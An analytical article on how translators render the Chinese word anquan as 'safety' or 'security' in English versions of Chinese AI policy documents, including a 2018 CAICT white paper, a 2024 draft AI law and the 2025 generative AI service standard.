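# The Chinese word anquan and the translation of AI safety and security policy

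## What anquan means and why English needs two words for it

In April 2025 China issued a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求. The standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "Basic Safety Requirements" instead.

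Both titles use valid translations of anquan (安全), the ordinary Chinese word for freedom from danger, which covers what English divides into safety and security. A seat belt is an "anquan belt" in Chinese, and the UN Security Council is the "anquan council". Chinese speakers manage with one word, much as English speakers manage with "know" where French has two verbs.

A translator has to render anquan as "safety" or "security", and in writing about AI that choice can greatly change what readers conclude. "AI safety" makes many English readers think of systems that cause unintended harm or, at the extreme, escape human control. "AI security" makes them think of hackers, stolen models and spies. In official Chinese usage, anquan also covers the protection of Communist Party rule, which neither English word brings to mind.

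### The engineering distinction

Engineers who write in English distinguish fairly strictly between "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026) explains the difference to Chinese computer scientists in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"). A system is safe if it does not cause intolerable harm to people, property, the environment or its own mission, both in its intended use and under misuse its makers could reasonably foresee. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for standards writers, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The harm can be unintentional, as when a part wears out, a sensor performs worse than its designers assumed, or an operator presses the wrong button.

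Security means protecting a system, its data and its services from people, whether they are attackers, abusers, disloyal insiders or unauthorized users. For information, the standard ISO/IEC 27000 lists three properties to preserve: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Zhao borrows a distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems. Safety is about the harm a system may do to its environment, and security is about the harm the environment may do to the system. If a kettle's handle comes off and the cook is scalded, that is a safety failure. A burglar who forces the lock on the back door has breached the security of the house. A cyberattack that disables a train's brakes involves both, because the environment harms the system, which then harms its passengers. Safety features can also weaken security. An emergency maintenance password or a remote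 diagnostic port, fitted to keep a machine safe, may let an intruder in.

The distinction matters in practice because safety and security work rely on different evidence. Safety engineers analyse hazards and collect failure rates, while security engineers model threats, map attack paths and try to break in. Unlike a worn brake pad, an attacker has goals and adapts, so even a very low failure rate doesn't show what someone with the maintenance password could do.

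English usage is less consistent than this suggests. Some writers distinguish the two words by intention instead of direction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, assigns unintentional harm to safety and intentional harm to security. The two tests mostly agree, but they differ on misuse. If somebody uses a chatbot to write malware, the harm is deliberate, so by intention this is a security matter. But nobody has attacked the chatbot, and the harm runs outward from the system, so by direction it is a safety matter.

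Industry usage is looser still. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network equipment company, says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both terms inconsistently. Its own definition of AI safety includes fairness, transparency and human values, which goes well beyond the everyday meaning of safety. Governments also change their terms. As Zhao recounts, Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse. A translator therefore has no fixed English usage to match.

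### What the compounds settle

In official Chinese, anquan is usually the second half of a compound, and the first half often determines whether it is translated as "safety" or "security." The best source of examples is *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper that the Chinese government published in 2025 and that has an edition with Chinese and English side by side. Most of the pairs below come from it; "functional safety" comes from the engineering standards that Zhao surveys.

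| Chinese | English | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 功能安全 | functional safety | control systems that must work for a machine to be safe |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety | accidents at work |
| 食品安全 | food safety | food that makes people ill |
| 粮食安全 | food security | having enough grain |
| 网络安全 | cybersecurity | networks and their data |
| 国家安全 | national security | the state, in a very broad sense |
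| 核安全 | nuclear safety and security | reactor accidents, and theft or sabotage |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity | laboratory accidents, and deliberate release |
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety, AI security, or both | open |

The two food entries show that Chinese can distinguish food safety from food security as clearly as English does. English changes the second word, while Chinese keeps anquan and changes the first from foodstuffs (食品) to grain (粮食). A translator who knows this convention can preserve the distinction in either direction.

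Even when a Chinese term has a settled English translation, the two may not cover the same subjects. China's Cybersecurity Law is an example. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the version that took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 76 defines 网络安全 as the capability to keep networks running reliably by preventing attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents. An engineer would call that security with some safety mixed in. The law's chapter on "network information security" protects personal data, but it also requires network operators to delete information whose publication the law prohibits, keep records of it and report it. Many English readers would call that duty content moderation or censorship, and would not look for it in a cybersecurity law.

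人工智能安全 has no settled English translation. Putting "artificial intelligence" in front of anquan leaves open whether the AI does the harm, is under attack or is the attacker's tool. The white paper uses "AI safety and security". SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards-making, published an English agenda after a meeting of China's cybersecurity standards committee that lists a working group on "AI Security". The group's business in spring 2026 included the security of AI-written code, which fits the name well, but also human-like companion services and a guideline on minors, for which most English speakers would say "safety".

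The same problem affects word counts. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese AI policy texts, records anquan 196 times in its Chinese material, against 371 for "artificial intelligence", and its table translates the word only as "safety". Because anquan also means "security", that figure can't be compared directly with a count of "safety" alone in American documents.

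### The political meaning

The white paper is also the clearest official source for what anquan means in politics. Its subject is the comprehensive view of national security (总体国家安全观), or "holistic approach" in the official English, which holds that the state should treat dangers of every sort as one connected field. Xi Jinping put it forward on 15 April 2014 at the first full meeting of the Party's new Central Commission for National Security. The white paper lists twenty domains, starting with politics, the military and territory, and including finance, culture, food, the deep sea and the polar regions. Artificial intelligence is nineteenth, between biology and data. The white paper says the list will change as the country develops.

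Under "national security", the white paper includes the armies and spies a reader would expect, but also the 21,800 workplace accidents reported in 2024, the supervision of food and medicines, and the murder rate. Anquan covers all of these, so the grouping looks less odd in Chinese than in English.

The domains are not equal. The comprehensive view has the people's safety as its aim and political security (政治安全) as its foundation. The white paper calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and defines it as the security of state power and of the political system, above all the Communist Party's governing position and the socialist system. The Chinese sentence that sets out this order uses anquan for both the people and politics, while the English version uses "safety" for the people and "security" for politics. The translation is good English, but it hides the fact that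 the sentence ranks kinds of the same thing.

The white paper's passage on AI is short and fairly technical, and it does not mention Party rule. It describes a system for regulating and assessing AI safety and security, and protective measures covering personnel, technology, infrastructure and management. Elsewhere, the white paper says that security in all domains other than politics should be planned "from the perspective of safeguarding political stability" (the Chinese text has "political security", not "political stability"), so that non-political risks do not grow into political ones. Under that doctrine, no domain is wholly separate from politics, and AI is one of the domains listed.

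Not every Chinese document on 人工智能安全 is about the Party. Because a doctrine is not a rule, the link has to be found in particular texts. Article 3 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires cybersecurity work to uphold Party leadership and follow the comprehensive view, and Article 20 provides for research on AI, monitoring of its risks and supervision of its security. Standards can be more concrete. According to the introduction in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a 2024 draft on data annotation (the labelling of examples from which a model learns), "safety and security" in the draft includes people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of content that criticises Party rule.

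When applied to AI, political security covers both accidents and attacks, so neither "safety" nor "security" alone can convey it. A chatbot may volunteer a forbidden remark about Chinese history that neither its maker nor its user wanted, which looks like an accident, or a user may coax the same remark out of it with a clever prompt, which looks more like an attack. The authorities object to the remark in both cases. The white paper gives some support to a narrower reading, in which political security is ordinary security with the Party as the asset to protect, since much of its political chapter is about infiltration, subversion and other acts by "hostile forces". But that reading doesn't account for the authorities' objection to remarks a chatbot makes by accident.

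### Attacks, accidents and political control

Three concerns cover nearly everything that Chinese AI documents put under anquan, and they separate the documents better than the two English words do.

Attacks are hostile acts against an AI system or with one, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data, or using it to write malware. Misuse by someone who means harm counts as an attack, whichever test of "security" one prefers. Accidents are harms from AI that nobody intended, such as wrong medical advice, a driving system that fails to detect a pedestrian, or a powerful system that its operators can no longer control. Political control means controlling content or conduct that threatens Party rule, whether or not the threat is intended.

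Most of the documents touch more than one of these concerns, so it is usually more useful to ask how much of a text each one takes up. Rules on content also need some care in classifying. Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids inciting subversion of state power in the same sentence as promoting terrorism, spreading pornography and infringing people's privacy. Only part of such a list is political control in the strict sense, and many countries without a ruling party to protect have rules against the rest.

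### What a translator can do

Four ways of handling anquan are in use, each with its own cost.

- Use one English word throughout. In SESEC's agenda nearly every title from the AI working group has "security". A reader can then follow the term from one document to the next, at the price of phrases like "Application Security of Artificial Intelligence Technology Involving Minors", where the likely subject is children's safety.
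- Choose case by case. CSET's translation of the data annotation draft has "safety", "security", "safety and security" or "safety or security", as the translator judged best. The English is more natural and often more exact, but every choice is an interpretation, and someone who searches the text for "security" will miss part of what the Chinese puts under the same word.
- Write "safety and security", as the white paper does for AI and for nuclear matters. This excludes neither sense. It can suggest that the authors had two programmes in mind when they wrote one word, and the political meaning is still invisible.
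- Keep anquan and explain it in a note. Nothing gets lost this way, but the solution suits a scholarly article much better than a title or a headline.

Official translators are inconsistent too. One sentence of the white paper on industrial accidents uses anquan three times, and the English version has "workplace safety", then "security supervision", then "workplace safety" again, though nothing in the Chinese explains the change. Zhao would address the problem in the Chinese text, by having authors write anbao (安保), a narrower word for protective security, whenever they mean "security".

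### Who writes the English

Many English titles come from the Chinese issuers. The main Chinese issuer of AI standards is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. The *Cyber Policy Portal Database* of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, dates the committee to April 2002 and still lists it under an older name, which has "information security" instead of "cybersecurity". TC260's chairman in 2026, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

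Sources differ on where the CAC belongs. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it as the public name of the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, while the China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media, places it directly under the Party's Propaganda Department. Both accounts place the regulator within the Party apparatus, which helps explain why technical standards and political content so often appear in the same document.

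TC260's standards mostly carry the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended national standard. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, notes that such standards are generally not mandatory but give companies a good reference point for obeying the law. The pressure to comply is greater for public chatbots because, according to the China Media Project, a company must file its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model in China.

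Outside China, CSET produces many of the full English translations. A translation company drafts some of them, and CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, edits the drafts. Stanford University's DigiChina project translated the original Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and CSET still refers readers to that translation. Law firms translate titles and selected clauses for clients, and news media and newsletters do the same for other readers.

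These producers work at very different speeds. China published the 2025 standard on generative AI services online on 30 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 November; CSET's full translation is dated 28 May 2026. CSET (2025) found that China often withholds the full text of new generative AI standards for months, which leaves readers in any language with little more than a title. The newsletters are quicker. When TC260 released the forerunner of the 2025 standard in February 2024, Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reported it the same day under the committee's own English title. By the time CSET's translation appeared on 4 April, the word "security" had been in circulation for five weeks.

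## The 2018 AI white paper and the 2024 draft AI law: one English word or two

Two translations show how using one English word for anquan, or choosing case by case, works over a long text. DigiChina used "security" almost throughout its excerpts from a 2018 think-tank white paper. CSET alternated between "safety" and "security" in its translation of a 2024 draft AI law.

### How the white paper divides anquan

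The white paper, 人工智能安全白皮书, is by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, identify as a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The bibliography of *人工智能安全*, a later Chinese book on the subject, dates the paper to 18 September 2018 and credits it to CAICT's 安全研究所, whose name also contains anquan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts from the paper appeared five months later under the title "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper".

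CAICT divided AI anquan into three parts: reducing the risks that come from immature technology and malicious use, applying AI to cybersecurity and public safety, and building a management system so that AI develops safely and steadily. The second part would surprise most English readers, because protective uses of AI, such as software that spots network intruders, are not the first thing that "AI safety" or even "AI security" brings to mind.

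The risks come under six headings. The last column below sorts them by attacks, accidents and political control, which CAICT did not do.

| Heading in DigiChina's English | CAICT's examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | flaws and backdoors in networks and learning frameworks | attacks |
| Data security | biased training data, tampering, leaks of private data | accidents and attacks |
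| Algorithmic security | opaque algorithms, defective models | accidents |
| Information security | AI used to spread information, content of smart products | partly political control |
| Societal security | structural unemployment, ethical harm, physical injury | partly accidents |
| National security | military uses, threats to the political system through public opinion | attacks and political control |

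CAICT restated this scheme in Chinese in August 2019 in *人工智能数据安全白皮书*, a white paper on AI and data. Its first four headings, 网络安全, 数据安全, 算法安全 and 信息安全, all end in anquan. Three of them have familiar English names that include "security". 算法安全 has no such name, and it covers models that are unexplainable or badly designed, which an engineer would mostly call safety problems. The English term "algorithmic security" uses "security" to match the other three.

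Political control appears in the scheme both among the risks, as a danger to the political system, and among the uses of AI that CAICT recommended, which include "information censorship" and monitoring public opinion online. CAICT wanted AI to help people review large volumes of harmful content quickly, and presented opinion monitoring as a way to ensure national security. Readers would hardly expect this from the title "AI Security White Paper", and would expect it even less from "AI Safety White Paper".

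### Asimov under the heading of security

CAICT introduced its definition with a short history. It runs from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to the Asilomar Principles of 2017, a list of 23 guidelines for AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk supported. CAICT concluded from this history that people have long wondered how to make AI "more secure and ethical", in DigiChina's translation.

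Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being. The machine would cause the harm and no attacker is involved, so this is safety by either of the usual tests. With "secure" in the translation, an English reader might think that CAICT had confused robots that hurt people with robots that hackers take over, or had included the famous names in a cybersecurity paper just for show. "Safer and more ethical" would have made it clear that CAICT was joining a debate the reader already knew.

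A similar problem arises with driverless cars. CAICT warned that automatic driving and intelligent robots were still immature and might lead to "security incidents", in DigiChina's translation. An ordinary crash fits the passage better than the hijacked car this phrase suggests to an English reader, because CAICT gave immaturity as the cause and its remedy was to guide public opinion so that people would worry less. The 2019 data paper supports this reading. Its data anquan risks include a fatal Tesla crash in which the driving system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky. The same paragraph describes a printed pattern that researchers in Leuven used to evade AI video surveillance. CAICT put the accident and the attack under one heading, as two ways in which abnormal data can make a system go wrong.

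If a translator must choose one word for the whole paper, "security" is still the better choice, even though it doesn't suit the Asimov passage. Much of the framework covers backdoors, intrusion detection and military risk, for which "safety" would be clearly wrong.

The title could have misled someone who read nothing else, but those who wrote about the paper at the time knew that it covered both safety and security. The specialists closest to the translation used both words, though the title had only one. A day after the translation appeared, Tai and colleagues described the framework as covering "security and safety risks". DigiChina also asked eight experts to comment, and in *Online Symposium* Triolo and Stix called the paper a document on "AI and security/safety".

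### Other titles, other choices

Translators of similar documents made different choices, sometimes within the same project. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of another Chinese white paper, on AI standardization, came out eight months before the white paper's English excerpts and had a section headed "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". Jeffrey Ding translated that document, and Paul Triolo, who later wrote "security/safety", edited it.

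On the date of the CAICT paper, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai produced an initiative called 人工智能安全发展上海倡议. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018), a China Daily report, gives its English name as the "Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development". This name translates the single word anquan as both "safe" and "secure", while the report's headline uses only "security". The initiative asked for "security oversight" of machines that improve or copy themselves, which English speakers nearly always treat as an AI safety concern.

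CSET translated the title of the conference's guidelines of the following year, 人工智能安全与法治导则 (WAIC, 2019), as "Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines", using only "security" for anquan. The problems listed in CSET's summary include hackers, but also bugs, algorithmic bias and structural unemployment.

Ding has since settled on a slash. His newsletter covers a later CAICT study under the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In his own commentary he drops the slash when one word is clearly better. He writes of "AI security risks" when discussing research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and of CAICT's "AI Safety benchmark" when discussing a set of tests that once included power-seeking. A slash works well in a title, but few readers would accept it in every sentence of a long report.

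CAICT's own usage has also moved further from cybersecurity. In its January 2026 report on AI anquan governance, it contrasts AI anquan with traditional network and data security, arguing that the risks take more varied forms, testing is harder and older management methods fit poorly. A translator who kept "AI security" from 2019 would now have to explain how it differs from network and data security.

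### The draft law, case by case

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a statute of 96 articles. The seven experts who drafted it were mostly law professors, and one, Cheng Ying, worked at CAICT. The draft appeared on WeChat on 16 March 2024, marked as a scholars' proposal, and CSET published a translation on 2 May. The draft remained a proposal, and the AI provision that China did enact is Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law.

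In a note to Article 4, under which the state "assures the safety of AI", CSET's translator reports choosing "safety" or "security" case by case but gives no further guidance on how.

The table compares six articles. The Chinese column gives the standard equivalents of CSET's English, not quotations from the draft.

| Article | CSET's English | Usual Chinese | Does the text settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
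| 9, human supervision | safety risks | 安全风险 | no |
| 41, general duties | security obligations, security incidents | 安全义务, 安全事件 | for attacks, yes; for incidents, no |
| 42, assessment before release | security risk assessment | 安全风险评估 | no, and its contents lean towards safety |
| 47, online content | content security | 内容安全 | neither word fits; convention decides |
| 77, general-purpose AI | safety assessments | 安全评估 | mostly |
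| 78, international governance | global security, AI safety risks | 全球安全观, 安全风险 | partly |

The method works best in Article 41, which requires developers and providers to look for vulnerabilities in their software and watch for attacks in real time, so "security" follows from the text. The word is harder to justify in "AI security incidents," which the same article tells them to prevent. Article 43 requires a company to report major incidents to the authorities. If a driverless car hit a pedestrian and no hacker was involved, someone reading "security incident" would probably conclude that the company need not report the crash under Article 43. The Chinese phrase leaves this open, and Article 63, which tells officials to grade incidents by how severe and widespread the harm is, suggests that the company should report it.

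The translation of Articles 9 and 42 is harder to defend. Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess the "safety risks" of their products, while Article 42 requires a "security risk assessment" before release. That assessment covers bias and discrimination, effects on the public interest and individual rights, ethics review, and whether the protective measures are adequate. The list does not mention attackers. In English, these look like two duties about two kinds of risk. If both articles use 安全风险, as seems likely, Article 42 sets out the procedure for the duty in Article 9.

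Using two English words for anquan could obscure a link between two articles of the draft law for foreign lawyers and policy analysts who compare its articles in English. Article 55 requires developers and providers of "critical AI" (AI used in critical infrastructure, for example, or very large foundation models) to tell users about "security risks" they discover. Article 89 allows punitive damages against a party that knew of "significant safety risks" and did nothing. Because the Chinese term is the same in both articles, a company's warning to its users would help prove that it knew of the risk. With two English terms, its lawyer could argue that the warning was about a different kind of risk from the one the company was accused of ignoring. The argument would not matter in court, because the draft is not law and an English translation would not bind a Chinese judge anyway.

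The text of Article 77 gives good support for "safety". It requires developers to use "value alignment" (training a system to act on human values) and to report regular assessments to the authorities, which English speakers would call AI safety work. But CSET also translates the system in question as "AGI", artificial general intelligence, although an earlier translator's note favors "general AI". The note reasonably points out that the draft defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields, without requiring it to resemble human cognition. A capable chatbot might qualify. Together, "AGI", "value alignment" and "safety" make the article look like a rule for some future superhuman machine, when the drafters may have had more ordinary systems in mind.

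In the English translation, one sentence of Article 78 says that China holds a vision of "global security", gives equal weight to development and "security", and guards against "AI safety risks". Each choice is sensible, since diplomats speak of global security and "AI safety risks" is the usual English phrase. But the Chinese sentence uses anquan throughout, so changing the word in English obscures the drafters' move from the state's general doctrine of anquan to the anquan of AI.

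Article 18 of the draft law promotes key technologies on the principles of "independent controllability, safety, and efficiency". "Safety" sounds natural here but is probably the wrong translation. Independent controllability (自主可控) means not depending on technology that others control, so the concern is probably that supplies could be cut off, and "security" would have been the obvious word. DigiChina used "secure and controllable" in the white paper, where CAICT discussed sensors, smart chips and the "stranglehold" on China's AI industry.

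Neither "safety" nor "security" fits Article 47 well. Its "content security" provisions require providers to stop their systems from generating false and harmful information and anything else the law prohibits, and to report illegal content to the authorities. This covers fraud and pornography as well as political speech. "Security" is the conventional translation, following "network information security" in the Cybersecurity Law. "Safety" would be no better, because it would make the article sound like a product standard.

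### Which method loses less

Translating anquan with one English word helps readers follow the term only if the translator always uses that word, and DigiChina sometimes did not. In CAICT's list of things to regulate, "safety management laws" appears a few lines away from "security management", and the tests CAICT proposed for self-driving cars and home robots are "safety supervision pilots". The translation changes from "public security" in one sentence to "public safety" in the next. "Security" also translates a different Chinese word. One of CAICT's six recommended uses of AI is "intelligent security", which in the 2019 restatement is 智能安防. Anfang (安防) is the trade term for guarding premises with equipment such as cameras and alarms. A reader who assumed that every "security" stood for anquan would therefore sometimes be wrong, and would miss the few places where anquan is translated as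 "safety".

CSET had tried something in between in 2020, with TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). The translator judged "security" the better word for most of that text, and a note states that debatable cases default to it. This is more useful than it looks. "Safety" in that translation marks a place where the translator felt sure, while "security" may mean only that there was doubt. Neither word tells a reader as much in the draft law. (CSET used yet another note for its translation of the generative AI standard.)

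A change in translation policy can also look like a change in what the Chinese means. In the preface to the 2019 paper, Xi Jinping asks for the "security, reliability, and control" of AI. Article 7 of the draft law calls for the "safety and reliability" of AI products, in a translation by the same company, Etcetera Language Group, with the same CSET editor. The Chinese words behind "security, reliability" and "safety and reliability" are very probably the same. It is more likely that the translators stopped using "security" as their default for anquan than that Chinese thinking moved from security to safety between 2019 and 2024, as a reader comparing the two English texts could conclude.

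The translation choices arguably suited neither document. A white paper is discursive, and its readers want to know what each passage is about, so a translator can reasonably use "safer" in a passage about Asimov and "security" in one about backdoors. But lawyers generally presume that a term in a statute keeps its meaning from one article to the next, and a translator who varies the term to improve the English hides the repetition they rely on. Using one English word throughout the draft law would have been clumsier but more useful.

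CSET's translation of Zhang and colleagues' draft gives the Chinese in brackets after many terms, including "shall" (应当) and "visible identifiers" (显式标识). If CSET had also printed 安全风险 after "safety risks" in Article 9 and after "security risk" in Article 42, the English would have stayed natural and readers could have seen whether the two articles concerned the same thing.

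## The generative AI service standard and its two English titles

CSET's translator chose between "safety" and "security" in the draft AI law without explaining how. CSET does explain its choice for the generative AI service standard. Its footnote acknowledges that the standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET uses "safety" in most places because, in its view, the standard mainly discusses preventing "accidents or unforeseen problems" rather than "deliberate abuse or sabotage".

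Anyone can check that claim against the standard, and it is about half right. The standard has few clauses on sabotage, but a large part of it deals with content that the Chinese authorities forbid, which fits under neither accidents nor abuse.

### Four versions of one text

| Version | Published in Chinese | CSET's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft technical document | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 |
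| Final technical document, TC260-003 | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 |
| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| National standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | issued 25 April 2025, online 30 June, in force 1 November | 28 May 2026 |

The 2025 standard applies to anyone who offers the public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Its three main parts cover training data, the model and the measures around the service. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard* explains that a national standard was needed because the government's 2023 rules on generative AI were broad and companies wanted detailed guidance. Some of these companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, alongside universities, China's computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

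CSET wrote its footnote for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the translation of the first draft. It repeated the note word for word in the other three translations, although the Chinese text changed substantially in between.

The drafters' own English title has been just as stable. It appears under the Chinese title on the cover of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), adds only the first two words. Neither document gives a reason for "security", but habit would be enough to explain it, since the committee works on cybersecurity and the only standard the text incorporates by reference is an information security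 glossary.

Another translation suggests that the standard's drafters use "security" out of habit. In 2025 they defined 安全性数据标注, the labelling of examples that teach a model to give acceptable answers, and translated it as "security data annotation". English-speaking engineers would normally call this safety data, and the training that uses it safety fine-tuning, as CSET does. The official title is therefore weak evidence that the drafters had attackers in mind.

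### The 31 risks

The standard's rules on choosing data, labelling it and testing the model all refer to Appendix A, which lists, in five groups, 31 anquan risks of training data and generated content. CSET calls them "safety risks", while Geopolitechs called them "security risks" in 2024. The number of risks and the groups have not changed since the first draft. The last column sorts the groups into attacks, accidents and political control, a classification that TC260 did not make.

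| Group | Risks | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | partly political control |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | accidents |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | accidents, and misconduct by the provider |
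| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | accidents |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | gross errors in medical or financial information | accidents |

Three to five of the 31 risks can fairly be counted as political. Three are political control in the strict sense: inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity and social stability. The same group of eight includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, but many other governments restrict these too. The last two in the group, "false and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws", could cover an online fraud or a political rumour, depending on who applies them.

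Most of the other risks are accidental. A model may pick up a prejudice from its training data, repeat somebody's private details or give dangerous medical advice without anyone intending it. The commercial group fits less well, because a provider that uses its data or platform to squeeze out competitors does so on purpose, though without attacking anybody's system or threatening Party rule.

None of the 31 listed risks is an attack on a model, such as model theft, data poisoning or jailbreaking. The list also omits instructions for malware or weapons, unless "other content prohibited by laws" covers them.

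TC260 defined most of the risks in Appendix A by what the data or the answer contains, whatever the cause. CSET's distinction between accidents and deliberate abuse therefore doesn't affect how they are classified. An attacker could bring about many of the listed harms, for instance by tricking a chatbot into defaming someone, but the defamatory answer would be the same risk if the chatbot had produced it by accident.

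Engineers have two tests for telling safety from security, one based on the direction of harm and the other on intention. The direction test supports CSET's choice of "safety", because nearly all the harms listed in the appendix run from the system to the people around it. The intention test gives no clear answer, because the appendix contains little about anyone's intentions.

### Keywords, test questions and pass marks

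The numerical limits in the standard's content rules show its priorities better than the list of risks alone. Before collecting data, a company must sample each source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, and must not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, the company must sample it again and apply the same limit. It must then filter all the data before training.

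"Illegal and unhealthy" here refers mainly to 29 of the 31 risks, all except the two on accuracy and usefulness, so it covers more than the political censorship the phrase suggests. A source can fail the 5 percent test because it is full of pirated novels or calls for revolution.

For testing, the company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and another 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. Some risks have their own minimum within those totals.

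| Minimum for each risk | Core values (8 risks) | Discrimination (9 risks) | All others (14 risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 200 | 100 | none |
| Test questions | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Questions to refuse | 20 | 20 | none |

The minimums add up to 1,600 keywords for core values and 900 for discrimination, and companies can distribute the other 7,500 as they like. A company could meet the minimum for the three strictly political risks with 600 keywords. The minimum number of test questions is the same for age discrimination as for subversion. The keyword minimums are higher for political content, but these requirements don't justify describing the standard as mainly a censorship manual.

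To test the model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand, then do the same with software. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They also draw 300 of the questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them.

A model that refuses to discuss politics will fail. The company needs a further 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of them. The standard contains no example answers. Companies write both the questions and the criteria for recognising a bad answer.

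These numbers mostly measure safety in the engineering sense. A 90 percent pass mark on randomly chosen questions shows how a model behaves in fairly ordinary use but, like any failure rate, shows little about what an attacker could do. On this point, the text supports "safety" in CSET's title over "security" in the standard's own English title.

The numbers also differ in how binding they are. The 5 percent and 90 percent limits use 应 ("shall"). The size of the keyword library was a requirement in the 2023 draft, became a recommendation (宜, "should") in TC260-003 and moved in 2025 to an appendix for reference only. Appendix A was normative (binding within the document) in TC260-003 but is now for reference only. That change has limited effect because a binding clause still defines the 90 percent pass mark by the 31 risks.

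### Clauses about attackers

The 2025 standard also contains five requirements that any security engineer would recognise.

- Companies must regularly audit their development frameworks and code, and fix vulnerabilities.
- They must regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted and can trigger later.
- They must monitor what users and others put into the model, to guard against injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model go wrong).
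- They must keep the environment in which they train a model separate from the one in which it serves users, to prevent leaks and improper access.
- If a model runs on a phone or other device, they must repair its vulnerabilities promptly, for example by sending out a security patch.

Two further clauses deal with abuse by users. The model must refuse questions that are plainly meant to elicit forbidden content, and companies must suspend users who keep entering such content. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose and announce its own limit. Such behavior by users is "deliberate abuse" in CSET's terms, but if the content is political, the purpose of the rule is political control.

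The October 2023 draft had none of the five requirements. TC260-003 introduced the code audits, the monitoring for malicious input and the separate environments, and listed them under the stability and continuity of the service. The final standard made the check for backdoors a separate duty and added the rules for devices. CSET's reason was therefore most accurate for the version it originally addressed. On balance it still holds for the 2025 text, but the text now supports "security" more than it did when CSET first chose "safety".

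TC260-003 required companies to assess the supply chain of their chips, software and computing power, focusing on whether supplies would continue. The May 2024 draft kept this requirement, but the final standard dropped it. The concern was security of supply, as it probably was in Article 18 of the draft AI law, but this time CSET translated the phrase as "supply chain security".

The 2025 standard's Appendix B, which describes how to assess compliance, has much lighter checks for attacks than for content. Assessors test content by asking the model a thousand questions, but for malicious input they check that the company has a monitoring system, a detection plan and logs. The appendix does not require anyone to test the model by attacking it, and it sets no pass mark for resisting attacks.

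Even where the English translation uses "security", the subject may be content. The standard requires every device that runs a model to have what CSET translates as an "on-device security module". The module's listed functions are to review the model's output with a keyword library, log these reviews and update the keywords whenever the device is online, though an English reader would probably imagine something like antivirus software. The standard also calls for companies to update their main keyword library every week according to "actual cybersecurity requirements", in CSET's English, so "cybersecurity" here includes adding newly forbidden phrases to a list.

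CSET's "in most cases" allows "security" where the text is about attackers, but the translators did not always apply the rule consistently. They translated the heading 模型环境安全 as "Model Environment Security" in the requirement to separate the two environments, and as "Model Environment Safety" in the part of Appendix B that checks it. The protective measures required for a medical chatbot are "security protection measures" in the requirement and "safety protection measures" in the check.

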